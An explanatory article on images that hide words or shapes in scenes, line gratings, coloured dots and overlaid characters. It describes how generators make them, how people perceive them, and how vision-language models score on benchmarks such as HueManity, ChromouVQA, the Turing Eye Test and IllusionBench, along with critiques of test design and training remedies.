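# Images with hidden patterns as tests of machine vision

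## What a hidden-pattern image is and how the tests work

A hidden-pattern image is a picture whose details show one thing while its coarse layout forms a word, symbol or shape. The best-known example appeared on Reddit on September 18, 2023. According to the internet encyclopedia Know Your Meme, a user posted an AI-generated picture of people walking on a rainy street, and their dark clothing spelled the word "OBEY". Whiddington's *A New A.I.-Generation Technique Can Create Hypnotic Optical Art* describes seven people in evening dress. Up close, a viewer sees the people. When the viewer squints, steps back or shrinks the picture to a thumbnail, the coats and the gaps between them blur together and the word stands out.

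In a picture of a street that also contains a hidden word, the street is the surface scene and the word is the hidden pattern. The term "surface scene" comes from *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which studied hateful messages concealed this way. Researchers use such pictures to test vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. Most VLMs tested so far describe the surface scene and miss the hidden pattern.

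Recent models still miss text that people can read. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, collected 1,076 images, mostly profile photos, from a working content-moderation system and asked for a transcription of all the text in each. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a transcription matches the correct text, six people scored 98.6, Claude Opus 5 scored 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra 8.3. The collection grew out of cases in which the system's reviewing model had reported no text, so it probably leans towards images that models find hard. People also wrote the answer key, so the human score partly measures how well people agree with each other. Neither limitation comes close to explaining the gap of more than 70 points between people and the best model.

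### Why averaging reveals the pattern

An invented example with twelve grey pixels shows most of how a hidden-pattern image works. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The middle four pixels belong to the figure, say one stroke of a letter, and the other eight are background.

| | Ground | Figure | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pixels | 100, 200, 100, 200 | 50, 150, 50, 150 | 100, 200, 100, 200 |
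| Each pair averaged | 150, 150 | 100, 100 | 150, 150 |

In the original row, neighbouring pixels within a region differ by 100, while the two regions differ by only 50 on average, so the texture stands out more than the figure. Single pixel values do not reliably separate the regions, because a dark ground pixel (100) is darker than a bright figure pixel (150). A cut at 125 would put half of the figure and half of the ground on each side. Averaging each pair of neighbouring pixels removes the texture and keeps the difference between the regions, with the figure at 100 and the ground at 150.

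Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness changes across an image. The texture here has a high frequency because it goes from dark to light and back every two pixels, while the figure has a low one because it goes dark only once in the whole row. A low-pass filter removes the fast changes and keeps the slow ones, and averaging is the simplest kind.

Blurring averages each pixel in the row with the next one, which gives 150, 150, 150, 125, 100, 100, 100, 125, 150, 150, 150. The image keeps almost its full size, and the figure gets soft edges. Shrinking averages separate pairs and stores one number for each, so twelve pixels become six. Too much of either removes the figure, as when all twelve pixels are averaged to 133. The right amount depends on the size of the pattern and, in practice, on the model. When Peng and colleagues replaced their images with copies at one-eighth scale, Gemini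 3.1 Pro scored 27.9 and Claude Opus 5 scored 22.4. With copies of 40 by 40 pixels, Gemini's score rose to 44.9 and Claude's fell to 11.1.

Vision scientists built pictures on this principle long before image generators existed. In *Hybrid images*, Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006) added the low frequencies of one photograph to the high frequencies of another, so that the result looks like a tiger from nearby and a cheetah from across the room. In *Factorized Diffusion*, Geng, Park and Owens (2024) use the same decomposition, in which an image equals its blurred copy plus whatever the blur removed. A hybrid image takes the blurred part from one source and the remainder from another. Hidden-pattern images usually have a simpler coarse part, often just black letters on white, and a generator invents a scene to fit it.

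### How a generator combines a scene with a pattern

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time, and a text description steers each step towards the requested scene. But text is a poor way to specify a layout, because it is hard to describe where every dark patch of a street should fall.

Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023) fill that gap with ControlNet, which they present in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. It is an add-on that takes a second, guiding image, such as a sketch, an edge map or a human pose. They freeze the original generator and train a copy of the layers that encode its input. The copy learns to process the guiding image, and its output is added to that of the frozen layers. The weights connecting the two start at zero, so when training begins the combined system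 produces exactly what the generator would have produced alone. This protects the generator's existing ability to draw plausible scenes while the copy learns to influence them.

For an image like the street scene, the description supplies the people and the street, and the guiding image supplies the word. The generator has to satisfy both at every step, which it can do by placing naturally dark things, such as a coat, a doorway or a shadow, where the guide is dark. Whiddington traces the technique to attempts to make decorative QR codes, which pose the same problem because their black and white squares have to stay recognizable inside a picture of something else.

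A user can adjust how strongly the guiding image affects the result. In the row of pixels, weak guidance might darken the figure only slightly, so that its pixels alternate between 90 and 190. The regions then differ by 10 on average, and a viewer may not notice the pattern even after blurring. Strong guidance might lower the figure's pixels to 0 and 100. The regions then differ by 100 on average, as much as neighbouring pixels do, and the pattern is plain without squinting. Qu and colleagues found that as they strengthened the guidance, more of the generated images contained a complete message, but past a certain point viewers saw the message immediately. A test's difficulty therefore depends heavily on the guidance strength its makers choose, and accuracies from two collections are not directly comparable unless their patterns are about equally visible.

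### How people find the pattern

Stepping back can reveal a hidden pattern because the eye is most sensitive to a limited range of detail. Brady and Oliva (2012), in *Spatial Frequency Integration During Active Perception*, describe human vision as most sensitive to patterns of roughly 4 to 20 light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field. For example, a picture might span 10 degrees, with a texture of 100 cycles across it and letters whose strokes make about 5 cycles. The texture then has 10 cycles per degree, which is inside the sensitive range, and the letters have 0.5. From three times as far away, the picture spans a little over 3 degrees. The texture rises to about 30 cycles per degree and fades, while the letters, now at 1.5, remain visible.

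Brady and Oliva also point out that information about the coarse image reaches the viewer at almost any distance. The fine detail masks it up close but stops masking it as the viewer moves away.

People's reports also depend on what they saw a moment earlier. Brady and Oliva showed eight observers blends of two faces, one in the coarse layout and one in the detail. They first found the distance at which observers standing still judged the two faces equally strong. Observers who walked away from the screen kept seeing the detailed face for about a metre past that distance, while observers who walked towards the screen showed no such lag. Someone who has studied a surface scene up close may therefore need to be further away to see the hidden pattern than someone who approaches it from across the room.

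After the detail is lost, the viewer still has to see the remaining blobs as an object. People do this by figure-ground separation, in which the visual system treats some regions as a thing with a shape and the rest as background that continues behind it. The street picture can be divided in two ways. Up close, each person is a figure and the street is ground. From a distance, the dark letters are figures and everything between them is ground, including parts of the same people.

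Oliva and colleagues identified some of the factors that favour one division over the other. Viewers tend to group blobs as simply as possible, with few parts and symmetry where they can find it, so a symmetrical or repetitive coarse shape is hard to hide even from a short distance. A coarse shape is easiest to hide when its edges coincide with edges that the detailed scene would have anyway. In one of their images, an elephant's back runs along the horizon, and a nearby viewer takes the line for landscape. In another, a nearby viewer sees the outline of a motorcycle as a bicycle's shadow. The coats in the street picture plausibly hide the letters in the same way, since every letter edge is also the edge of a garment.

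Oliva and colleagues write that in a successful hybrid image, it is almost impossible to switch to the other interpretation by will alone. The viewer has to move closer or farther away. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report something similar in *SMSP*, where ten people looked for hidden characters. The participants focused on the background at first, then squinted or moved away without being told to.

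### How a vision-language model reads an image

A VLM can't change its view of an image, as a person can by moving their head, unless its developer gives it an image-editing tool. It usually processes the image as received, in roughly these steps.

1. Software resizes the image to dimensions that the model accepts. The rules differ between models, and a tester who sends a shrunken copy may not know whether the software enlarges it again.
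2. The model cuts the image into small square patches. An image 224 pixels wide with patches 14 pixels wide gives a grid of 16 by 16, so each letter of a four-letter word would get a strip at most four patches wide.
3. The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers, and then updates each vector in the light of the others over many layers.
4. The language model receives the resulting vectors, often after a step that merges neighbouring ones, together with the user's question, and writes an answer word by word.

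A patch that covers part of a coat helps form the letter only through how dark it is compared with patches further away, so the encoder has to keep the average brightness of each patch and compare it across the grid. Its training may do little to encourage this. Many VLMs use an encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, and Qu and colleagues point out that captions mostly describe the most prominent things in an image. A caption for the street picture would very likely mention the people.

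Peng and colleagues found that a clear trace of hidden text survives in the encoder of Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available VLM. They generated 500 pairs of images in which one member contained hidden text and the other did not. They averaged the encoder's vectors over each image and trained a very simple classifier on the averages to tell the two kinds apart. The chance that the classifier ranked a random image with text above a random one without was between 0.956 and 0.981, depending on the layer, where guessing would give 0.5.

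Information about which character is hidden survives much less well. The same kind of classifier peaked at 0.718 for a set of ten Chinese characters and at 0.612 for ten Latin letters. The figure for Chinese characters rose to 0.774 when Peng and colleagues averaged only the vectors lying exactly on the strokes, so part of the difficulty is picking the right patches out of a large grid.

A further experiment suggests that models have trouble using the information. Qwen3.5-9B scored 26.5 on the original moderation images and 59.0, with no further training, when each image was accompanied by a copy at one-eighth scale. The copy is computed from the original, so it adds no information. The evidence from inside the encoder comes from a single model and synthetic images, and the large commercial models may fail for somewhat different reasons. Still, these results fit better with the explanation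 that the model does not read out what its encoder has partly registered. Saying that the model cannot see the pattern looks too strong as a general description.

### Adversarial examples and geometric illusions

Hidden-pattern images are easy to confuse with two other kinds of deceptive picture. In a classic adversarial example, someone alters a photograph so slightly that people do not notice, and the change makes a machine name the wrong object. People are unaware of the very thing that misleads the machine. With a hidden pattern, people can find the thing in question, and the machine passes over it. The pattern need not be small or faint either: in the street picture it spans much of the frame. (Images can also carry content that a machine picks up and people do not.)

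Geometric and colour illusions mislead people instead. In the checker shadow illusion, two squares of a chessboard have identical pixels, yet nearly everyone sees one as darker. Other illusions make equal circles look different in size or equally tall figures look different in height. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, asked VLMs about five types of such illusions. A model that calls the two squares "the same" is right about the pixels but disagrees with human perception, so they counted "different" as humanlike and "same" as free of the illusion. Larger models tended to give the humanlike answer more often. The models date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

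A hidden word avoids the scoring problem because the word is in the picture and people read it, so a model that reports it is both correct and humanlike. This makes hidden-pattern images the more convenient test, but it also means that a model's score on them does not clearly predict whether it would misjudge the squares.

### What a fair test needs

A model can score low on hidden-pattern images for several reasons unrelated to the hiding. The most basic control is a plain version of the same pattern, such as the word in black on white. If a model cannot read that, or does not know the symbol, its failure on the hidden version is uninformative. Tu and colleagues pair each hidden string with a plain version, and Qu and colleagues test models on the guiding images themselves. In their 2023 illusion study, Zhang and colleagues had to discard a large share of the answers because the models could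 not tell that two objects were identical in a picture containing no illusion.

The test also needs a human score from people who had no part in choosing the images. Qu and colleagues had three members of their team look at every generated image and kept only those in which a majority found the message. This is a sensible way to remove failed images, but it makes human success on the remaining images close to certain. A separate group of participants, like the ten whom Tu and colleagues recruited, gives a real measurement. Researchers should also report the conditions, because a person who may squint, lean back and take a minute is doing a different task from a model that gets one fixed view, and being told that a word is present makes the task easier.

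A model that guesses will name the right digit out of ten 10% of the time and answer a yes-or-no question correctly 50% of the time, but it will almost never transcribe an unknown string correctly. An accuracy of 14% therefore means different things in different tests. On 100 images of single digits, it is not evidence that the model can see the digits, because guessing would often get between about 4 and 16 right.

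Tests most often lack a set of images with nothing hidden in them. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever it is asked whether a picture conceals a message. It scores 100% on a collection where every picture does, but on ordinary pictures it is wrong every time. Each of those wrong answers is a false alarm, a report of hidden content where there is none. Averaging the two success rates gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing. The main accuracy figures of Qu and colleagues count only hateful images, so they measure how many messages a model misses but not how often it raises false alarms. This hardly matters for untreated models that miss nearly everything, but it is important when testing remedies, because a prompt or filter that raises the number of detections may simply have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any picture. Transcription tasks are less exposed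 to this problem, since the model still has to produce the right letters.

The empty images should also come from the same process as the patterned ones. If the patterned images come from a generator and the empty ones are photographs, a classifier can succeed by recognising the generator's style. Peng and colleagues avoided this in their 500 pairs by also using ControlNet to make the text-free image in each pair, with an all-black guiding image. When they shuffled the "text" and "no text" labels as a check, the classifier's score fell to between 0.47 and 0.52.

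## Patterns in line gratings, coloured dots and distorted text

A test can hide a shape among parallel lines, coloured dots or overprinted letters, with no street or landscape to distract the viewer. A short program can draw these images, so the maker knows exactly which marks belong to the figure. Models have done badly on all three kinds, but a single defect in machine vision is not necessarily responsible, because the images require quite different abilities.

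### Line gratings

An abutting grating consists of two sets of parallel lines that meet along a border without lining up. In *Challenging deep learning models with image distortion*, Fan and Zeng (2023) used such gratings to test image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. A program can turn a digit into a grating in four steps.

1. It starts from a solid black digit, such as a 3, on a white page.
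2. It draws thin horizontal lines across the background at even spacing, for example in rows 0, 8, 16 and so on down the page.
3. It fills the digit with lines of the same thickness and spacing but shifts them by half a gap, to rows 4, 12, 20 and so on.
4. It erases the solid digit. Only the lines remain, and every line stops where it reaches the digit's edge.

People see a 3 with a clear edge, although no line traces that edge. Vision scientists call this an illusory contour, and Fan and Zeng note that a wide range of animal species perceive it too.

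Blurring revealed the figure in the previous section's row of grey pixels, but it does not reveal the digit in an abutting grating. One row in eight is black both inside and outside the digit, so both regions have an average brightness of about 223 out of 255, and a blur wide enough to merge the lines leaves an almost even grey. The viewer has to use fine detail, specifically where the lines end. Abutting gratings are therefore related to hidden-pattern images but don't strictly fit the definition, because their coarse layout shows almost nothing of the digit.

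Line spacing determines how much of a shape's edge the grating shows. A digit 200 pixels tall crosses 25 lines if they are 8 pixels apart but only 5 if they are 40 pixels apart, and with 5 lines a 3 could easily be mistaken for an 8. Fan and Zeng took their digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images 28 pixels on a side. Images that small have room for only a handful of lines, which is probably why they also made a high-resolution version. Their third set used silhouettes of objects.

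The tests covered networks trained from scratch and 109 others that were pretrained, either on the photo collection ImageNet or with various kinds of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Most of the networks did no better than random guessing, but one augmentation method, DeepAugment, improved performance greatly. It alters photographs by passing them through image-processing networks with randomly disturbed weights. DeepAugment doesn't draw abutting gratings, so the networks trained with it had apparently gained something more general than familiarity with the test.

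These were classifiers from 2023 or earlier, with no language component, and their scores are now out of date. The DeepAugment result is still useful because it shows that different training images can raise a network's accuracy well above chance on a pattern it had seemed unable to recognise.

### Coloured dots

An Ishihara plate is a field of coloured dots in which some form a digit in a different colour. Doctors use the plates to detect colour blindness. For *HueManity*, Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2025) generated 83,850 images in this style, each containing two characters. Their program fills a square canvas with non-overlapping circles and colours each one according to whether its centre falls inside a character. It then alters the colour of every circle, in part by multiplying its lightness by a random factor between 0.66 and 1.5.

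Suppose the figure's dots start with a red value of 150 and the background's with 120. After that one disturbance, the figure's dots range from 99 to 225 and the background's from 79 to 180. The ranges overlap, but the averages over many dots still differ, so dot images work much like the row of grey pixels and unlike the gratings.

Sixteen volunteers read 99.4% of the two-digit numbers and 93.3% of the strings that mixed letters and digits. Their few errors on the mixed strings came from pairs such as "s" and "S". GPT-4.1, the best of nine VLMs, read 33.6% of the numbers and 3.0% of the mixed strings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read 0.4% of the numbers. Random guessing among the 90 possible numbers would give 1.1%, so Claude must have favoured a narrower set of mostly wrong answers. Both models read every number in the plain black-and-white versions, so poor knowledge of digits can't explain the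 failure.

Grover and colleagues also trained ResNet-50, an older type of image classifier, on 2,000 of the dot images. It scored 96.5% on numbers and 94.5% on mixed strings. They take this as a sign that the VLMs probably fail because of their architecture or training. The result shows that the images contain enough information, but it is much weaker evidence about architecture, because the classifier was trained on the task and the VLMs were not. Putting a few solved examples in a VLM's prompt did not make up for this. With five examples, GPT-4.1 scored 31.0%, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini fell from 19.0% to 6.0%.

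*ChromouVQA* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) tests more than reading, with nine kinds of question about 70,200 dot images made from 17,100 plain silhouettes. A model may have to name an animal, add up hidden numbers or say which quarter of the image holds the largest shape. Ten people answered the same questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last column shows the effect of a training method explained in the next part.

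| Task | People | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the shapes | 97.4 | 19.2 | 52.8 | 0.8 | 87.9 |
| List the different shapes | 87.1 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 28.7 |
| Find the quarter with a different shape | 87.5 | 36.1 | 31.3 | 27.5 | 84.9 |
| Find the quarter with the largest shape | 100 | 53.9 | 59.3 | 26.3 | 89.8 |
| Order the quarters by shape size | 85.4 | 16.3 | 12.1 | 6.0 | 92.7 |
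| Name the text, number or animal | 89.7 | 19.0 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 47.7 |
| Name it when rotated | 81.6 | 11.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 28.0 |
| Name it when partly covered | 82.1 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 30.0 |
| Solve the hidden sum | 84.6 | 13.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 59.6 |
| Average of the nine tasks | 88.4 | 20.4 | 18.1 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Plain silhouettes | 100 | 77.4 | 86.7 | 60.4 | 71.9 |

The averages somewhat overstate the untrained models' ability, because guessing gives 25% on the two questions that ask for one quarter of the image and about 4% on the ordering question, which has 24 possible answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores close to chance on these three questions and close to zero on the rest. The plain silhouettes are a less reliable control than HueManity's, since even GPT-4o misses almost a quarter of them. Still, Claude Sonnet 4's drop from 86.7% to 1.7% is far too large for weak recognition of plain shapes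 to explain.

Zhang and colleagues varied the colours and the elements that fill the picture. They took some palettes from real Ishihara plates and sampled others, keeping hue and brightness moderately separate. Accuracy stayed fairly stable across the sampled palettes but fell on plates with three or four colours on each side. The elements included circles, polygons, stars and crosses. Crosses gave the worst results, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to their fragmented geometry. They also write that the gap between people and models widens when the colours are close. The stable results across the sampled palettes give that claim little support, though those palettes may not include colours close enough to test it.

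### Training a model to match dots with silhouettes

The remedy proposed in *ChromouVQA* is contrastive training, which teaches the vision encoder to represent a dot image much as it represents the plain silhouette of the same shape. For each image, the method averages the encoder's patch vectors into a single vector. It then compares the vector of a dot image, $c_i$, with the vectors $s_j$ of all the silhouettes in the current batch, and computes a loss:

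$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(c_i \cdot s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(c_i \cdot s_j/\tau)}$$

The dot product $c_i \cdot s_j$ measures how similar two vectors are. The parameter $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from poor ones, and Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.7. Suppose a dot image has a dot product of 1.4 with its own silhouette, and 0.7 and 0 with two others. Dividing these by $\tau$ and taking exponentials gives 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so the correct silhouette has a share of 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Training adjusts the encoder to bring that share closer to 1.

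The full method combines this contrastive loss, weighted by $\alpha$, with the ordinary question-answering loss, weighted by $1-\alpha$. Training for two passes over 10,800 pairs of silhouettes and dot images raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score from 6.9% to 61.0%. Two other open models, InternVL-2.5-8B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, reached 60.6% and 56.6%. The trained Qwen model was better than people at ordering shapes by size but named only about half as many shapes. It seems to have learned the shapes' positions and sizes better than their identities.

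The results for different values of $\alpha$ are more informative about the cause. With $\alpha = 0$, which is ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, Qwen reached 31.7%. A weight of 0.1 on the contrastive part raised that to 58.7%, and higher weights changed the score little, with 59.5% at $\alpha = 1$.

In that last case the model got no feedback on its answers. The contrastive loss depends only on the encoder's output, so it can't train anything that comes after the encoder. Once the encoder represented the dots differently, the language part answered most of the questions correctly with the same weights that had given 6.9%. This is strong evidence that the language part already had most of the skills it needed, at least for this model and this family of images.

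The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is less reliable because Zhang and colleagues used very small learning rates and only two passes over the data. Longer training on questions and answers might have narrowed the gap.

### The Turing Eye Test and where the failure lies

The Turing Eye Test, first released in July 2025, combines dots with three other kinds of image. Its first three tasks have 150 images each and the last has 40.

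- HiddenText uses ControlNet to work text into artistic pictures. It is the only one of the four tasks with a generated scene.
- 3DCaptcha shows five letters or digits as bumps in a wireframe. The program treats the brightness of a flat text image as height, picks a random viewpoint and draws the resulting surface with lines.
- ColorBlind hides two characters in Ishihara-style dots, with 20% of the background dots in similar but distinct distractor colours.
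- ChineseLigatures consists of compound characters, which merge several Chinese characters into one. GPT-4o drew them from real examples.

In one experiment, twelve models made 32 attempts at each image, with a setting that makes answers more varied. On the first attempt, the only score above zero was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.67% on the dots, or one image in 150. Even when one success in 32 attempts counted as solving an image, no model solved any captcha, more than one HiddenText image or more than two dot images. The best score on the compound characters was 5%, or two images in 40.

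In *Position*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the test to argue that more reasoning in words cannot repair such failures. They separate two possible sources of error. The first is the gap $\varepsilon_{\text{enc}}$ between the encoder's output and an ideal representation of the spatial information the task needs, and the second is the information $\varepsilon_{\text{proj}}$ lost when the model converts that output into vectors for the language part. If small changes in the representation produce only proportionally small changes in the correct answer, the error in the answer is at most $L(\varepsilon_{\text{enc}} + \varepsilon_{\text{proj}})$, where $L$ is a constant that depends on the task.

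This formula gives the argument little support, because it only sets an upper bound on the error, and the error can be small even when the bound is high. Gao and colleagues add that if the conversion turns two different images into the same vectors, no later reasoning can tell them apart. That is true, but only an experiment can show whether this happens to a particular hidden word.

In their training comparison, they fine-tuned different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on HiddenText, 3DCaptcha and ColorBlind to see which mattered. Neither training the language part nor putting solved examples in the prompt fixed the failure, but training the vision part brought rapid improvement. After this training, heat maps of the image regions that influenced the model's output covered more of the characters, though such maps only roughly indicate what a model uses.

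Training the vision part succeeded, which fits the $\alpha = 1$ result for the same model in *ChromouVQA*. In both cases an unchanged language part could answer once the vision part gave it better vectors, so it already contained usable knowledge of the characters. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss to a structure that leaves the reasoning to the language part. The trained model keeps that structure but solves images it previously failed, which counts against that part of their position.

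Training only the language part may have failed because the encoder discards the characters, or because it keeps them in a form that the language part cannot easily learn to use. Peng and colleagues found that the encoder of the related model Qwen3.5-9B registers the presence of hidden text much better than its identity, which suggests that both explanations are partly right. Better reasoning might therefore help a model notice that something is hidden, but the model would still need a better representation to name it.

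Gao and colleagues showed that the vision part can learn these patterns from examples. Because they trained and tested on images from the same generators, their result does not show whether the vision part would read a kind of hidden text that was not in its training images.

### Cut and overlaid characters

In *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025), Zhang, Xu and colleagues distorted text without hiding it in a texture or scene. They cut the characters of 100 four-character Chinese idioms in half horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and joined pieces of different characters into new ones. They also printed the first four letters of 100 eight-letter English words in red and the last four in green, then laid one half over the other, so that "hardware" became a red "hard" overlapping a green "ware".

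The English and Chinese images involve different tasks. In the English images every stroke keeps a distinct colour, so a viewer can follow the red strokes and then the green ones. In the Chinese images the strokes are clear, but the viewer must work out which characters the pieces came from. This is much easier for someone who knows the idiom, so the Chinese test is partly a test of language.

The ten human participants, all native speakers of the relevant language, reportedly scored 100% on both tasks. Zhang and colleagues elsewhere describe human accuracy as near-perfect, so the exact figure deserves some caution. No model got more than 5.2% of the idioms exactly right under any of three prompts. For the English words, the best result was about 20%, from GPT-5 with a detailed prompt. The models' accuracy varied a lot between words. None of them read "hardware" or "checksum", but they read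 "keyboard" correctly in 55.6% of cases, which matches 10 of the 18 combinations of nine models and two prompts.

The partial scores suggest that some models recovered parts of an idiom but not all of it. Qwen2-VL-7B never named an idiom correctly, but its answers had an average similarity of about 24% to the correct ones, the highest of any model.

More detailed prompts helped slightly. When the prompt explained that each character combined parts of two others, Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from 1.0% to 5.2%. Detailed prompts also helped consistently on the English words, even though they wrongly described the halves as "diagonally fused" when the images overlaid them in two colours. An accurate description might have helped more. The models may have failed partly because the prompts didn't explain what to look for, but these results don't suggest that better instructions would bring them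 close to human accuracy.

### Whether the failures share a cause

Low scores on every test are weak evidence for a single cause. If two abilities depend on the same skill, models that do better on one should tend to do better on the other. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores vary too little to check this.

Where the scores vary, the models don't rank in the same order on every task. On the same collection of dot images, Claude Sonnet 4 counted the shapes correctly 52.8% of the time, compared with 19.2% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o named the shapes correctly 19.0% of the time, compared with 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. Guessing probably accounts for some of the counting scores, because each image is likely to contain only a few shapes. Even so, a difference in one skill, separating figure from background, would not by itself explain why each model led on one task.

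The viewer's task also differs between these images. Averaging colour over a region reveals a figure made of dots, but it erases one made of shifted lines and would mix the red and green letters of an overlaid word. Human vision gives another reason to treat these abilities as separable, since someone with red-green colour blindness may fail an Ishihara plate but have no trouble with a black-and-white grating or ordinary print.

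The training experiments are better evidence that the failures occur in the same part of the model. Changing the vision part was enough to produce large gains on dots in both studies that tried it, and on wireframe captchas and text hidden in pictures in the Turing Eye Test. The failures may well also share a cause in how encoders are trained, since images paired with captions rarely require an encoder to learn any of these patterns. But grouping dots by colour and reading letters from a bent wireframe are separate skills, and training an encoder on one may not improve the other at all.

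For the cut idioms, it is unclear even which part of the model fails. A model might register every stroke and still fail to work out the phrase, and Zhang and colleagues did not train any part of a model to test this.

An experiment on transfer could separate these possibilities. Researchers would train only the vision part on dots, then test it on gratings, captchas and overlaid words, and perhaps on characters hidden in noise textures or in the motion of dots. Gains on all of these would suggest a general ability to separate figure from ground, while gains on dots alone would suggest separate failures. The closest existing result is from DeepAugment, which improved the reading of gratings without training on any, but Fan and Zeng applied it only to gratings. On present evidence, the failures on dots, captchas and text hidden in pictures probably stem from a shared weakness in the vision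 part, but it is unproven that a single missing skill explains all the failures.

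## IllusionBench: shapes formed by the parts of a scene

Each IllusionBench image shows a complete scene, such as a forest or a market, whose trees or stalls together form an object, a logo or an icon. A dot plate or a grating, by contrast, contains nothing to recognise except the hidden figure. Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built the collection to see whether a model reports the scene or the hidden shape. They also tested whether a network that learns to find shapes in some scenes can find them in others, a question that the training experiments on dots and captchas had not settled.

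*IllusionBench+* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is an unrelated benchmark, but one version of it is titled simply *IllusionBench*. It asks questions about 1,051 images, more than half of them photographs with a visual illusion, such as a man who seems to be drinking from a giant can. GPT-4o answered 80.59% of its true-or-false questions correctly. A reader could easily mistake this for a score on the hidden shapes of Hemmat and colleagues, where the model's best result was 35.1%.

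### Making and checking the images

Hemmat and colleagues gave ControlNet a black-and-white outline and a scene description of a word or two, such as "city" or "museum". They combined every outline with each of 11 scenes at several strengths of guidance. The object set has 6,864 images, made from 48 outlines, 11 scenes and 13 strengths. Its outlines belong to 16 classes, including a dolphin, a guitar, a teapot and a paper clip. The logo set has 5,577 images made from 39 logos of 21 brands. The icon set has 20,064 images made from 456 emojis. For the icons, the model being tested must classify each image into one of six broad categories, so an owl and a turtle both count as "animal".

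The team first chose a range of strengths at which the shapes looked clear to them. Volunteers then named the shapes in a random sample of images that covered all the strengths evenly. They correctly named 95.6% of the objects, 97.17% of the logos and 96.8% of the icons. The main text gives 60 volunteers and the appendix gives 106, so the actual number is uncertain.

Before the test, the volunteers saw solved examples and did a ten-image trial. The models had only a prompt, so Hemmat and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly. The caution is reasonable, but such a short introduction is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 percentage points, especially since giving the models solved examples hardly helped them.

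### Shape answers and scene answers

According to the prompt, the image contains a shape that elements of the background help to form. The model has to name the shape in one word, from a list that mixes all the shape names with all the scene names. For a dolphin made of clouds, "dolphin" is correct and counts towards shape recall, the share of images whose shape the model names. "Cloud" is a scene answer, and "guitar" matches neither the shape nor the scene. A separate question with the same list covers the background, and scene recall is the share of images whose background the model names. Since the questions are separate, a model that identifies both the shape and the scene in every image can score 100% on both measures.

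If a model names the scene when asked for the shape, it may have missed the shape or misunderstood the question. The shape was probably familiar to the model, because Hemmat and colleagues scored each model only on outlines it could name in plain black and white.

The mixed list also affects the accuracy expected from guessing. The object set has 27 options, so a random choice is right 3.7% of the time. A model that can't detect the shape but guesses only among the 16 shape names, the only possible correct answers, would be right 6.3% of the time.

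### Results without training on hidden shapes

Hemmat and colleagues tested 14 VLMs, all from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The table gives shape recall in per cent for five of the 14.

| | Objects | Logos | Icons |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the quality check | 95.6 | 97.2 | 96.8 |
| GPT-4o | 35.1 | 22.0 | 21.4 |
| Gemini-Flash | 31.5 | 34.0 | 27.4 |
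| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 26.6 | 25.9 | 11.8 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 19.9 | 25.7 | 1.1 |
| BLIPv2-T5 | 13.1 | 19.9 | 4.7 |
| Guessing among the shape names | 6.3 | 4.8 | 16.7 |
| Guessing among all the options | 3.7 | 3.1 | 5.9 |

All 12 open models scored below 16.7% on icons, which is what a model would get by ignoring the image and picking one of the six icon categories at random. InstructBLIP-7B scored 1.1%, well below even a random choice from the whole list, so it must have systematically favoured wrong answers. These were most likely scene names, since nearly all the models had higher scene recall than shape recall.

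According to the paper's text, GPT-4o beats the open models on all three sets and Gemini-Flash beats them on two. On the project's leaderboard by Hemmat and colleagues, Gemini-Flash beats them on all three and GPT-4o beats them on two, with six open models ahead of GPT-4o on logos. The two names are probably swapped in the text.

Solved examples in the prompt made little difference. Hemmat and colleagues gave up to eight examples to five models that accept several images, varying whether the examples included the test image's shape or scene. For most models, examples with the same shape left shape recall unchanged or lowered it. Rewording the instructions also made little difference in most cases, which counts against the idea that the models had merely misunderstood the question.

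LLaVA-Next scored 97.9% when given a single example that showed the right shape in a different scene, and 99.9% when the example could also match the scene. Hemmat and colleagues attribute these high scores to copying, because the label of the only example was also the correct answer. With more examples, the model's score fell close to zero, partly because it began to describe the picture at length instead of choosing a name.

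### Fine-tuning on some scenes and testing on others

For the training experiment, Hemmat and colleagues used CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. They trained it on objects hidden in clouds, forests, oceans, origami and sand dunes, and tested it on objects hidden in markets, cities, medieval villages, museums, Times Square and underwater ruins. The test outlines were also new, so the network could not succeed by memorising a particular teapot. It chose only among the 16 shape names, so chance accuracy was 6.3%.

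How much of CLIP they trained made a large difference:

- Learning a better text prompt while leaving the image encoder alone gave an accuracy of 13.62%.
- Training only the last layer of the encoder gave 22.36%.
- Training the whole encoder gave 73.00% with the best of several methods, which mixes blended pairs of images into the training.

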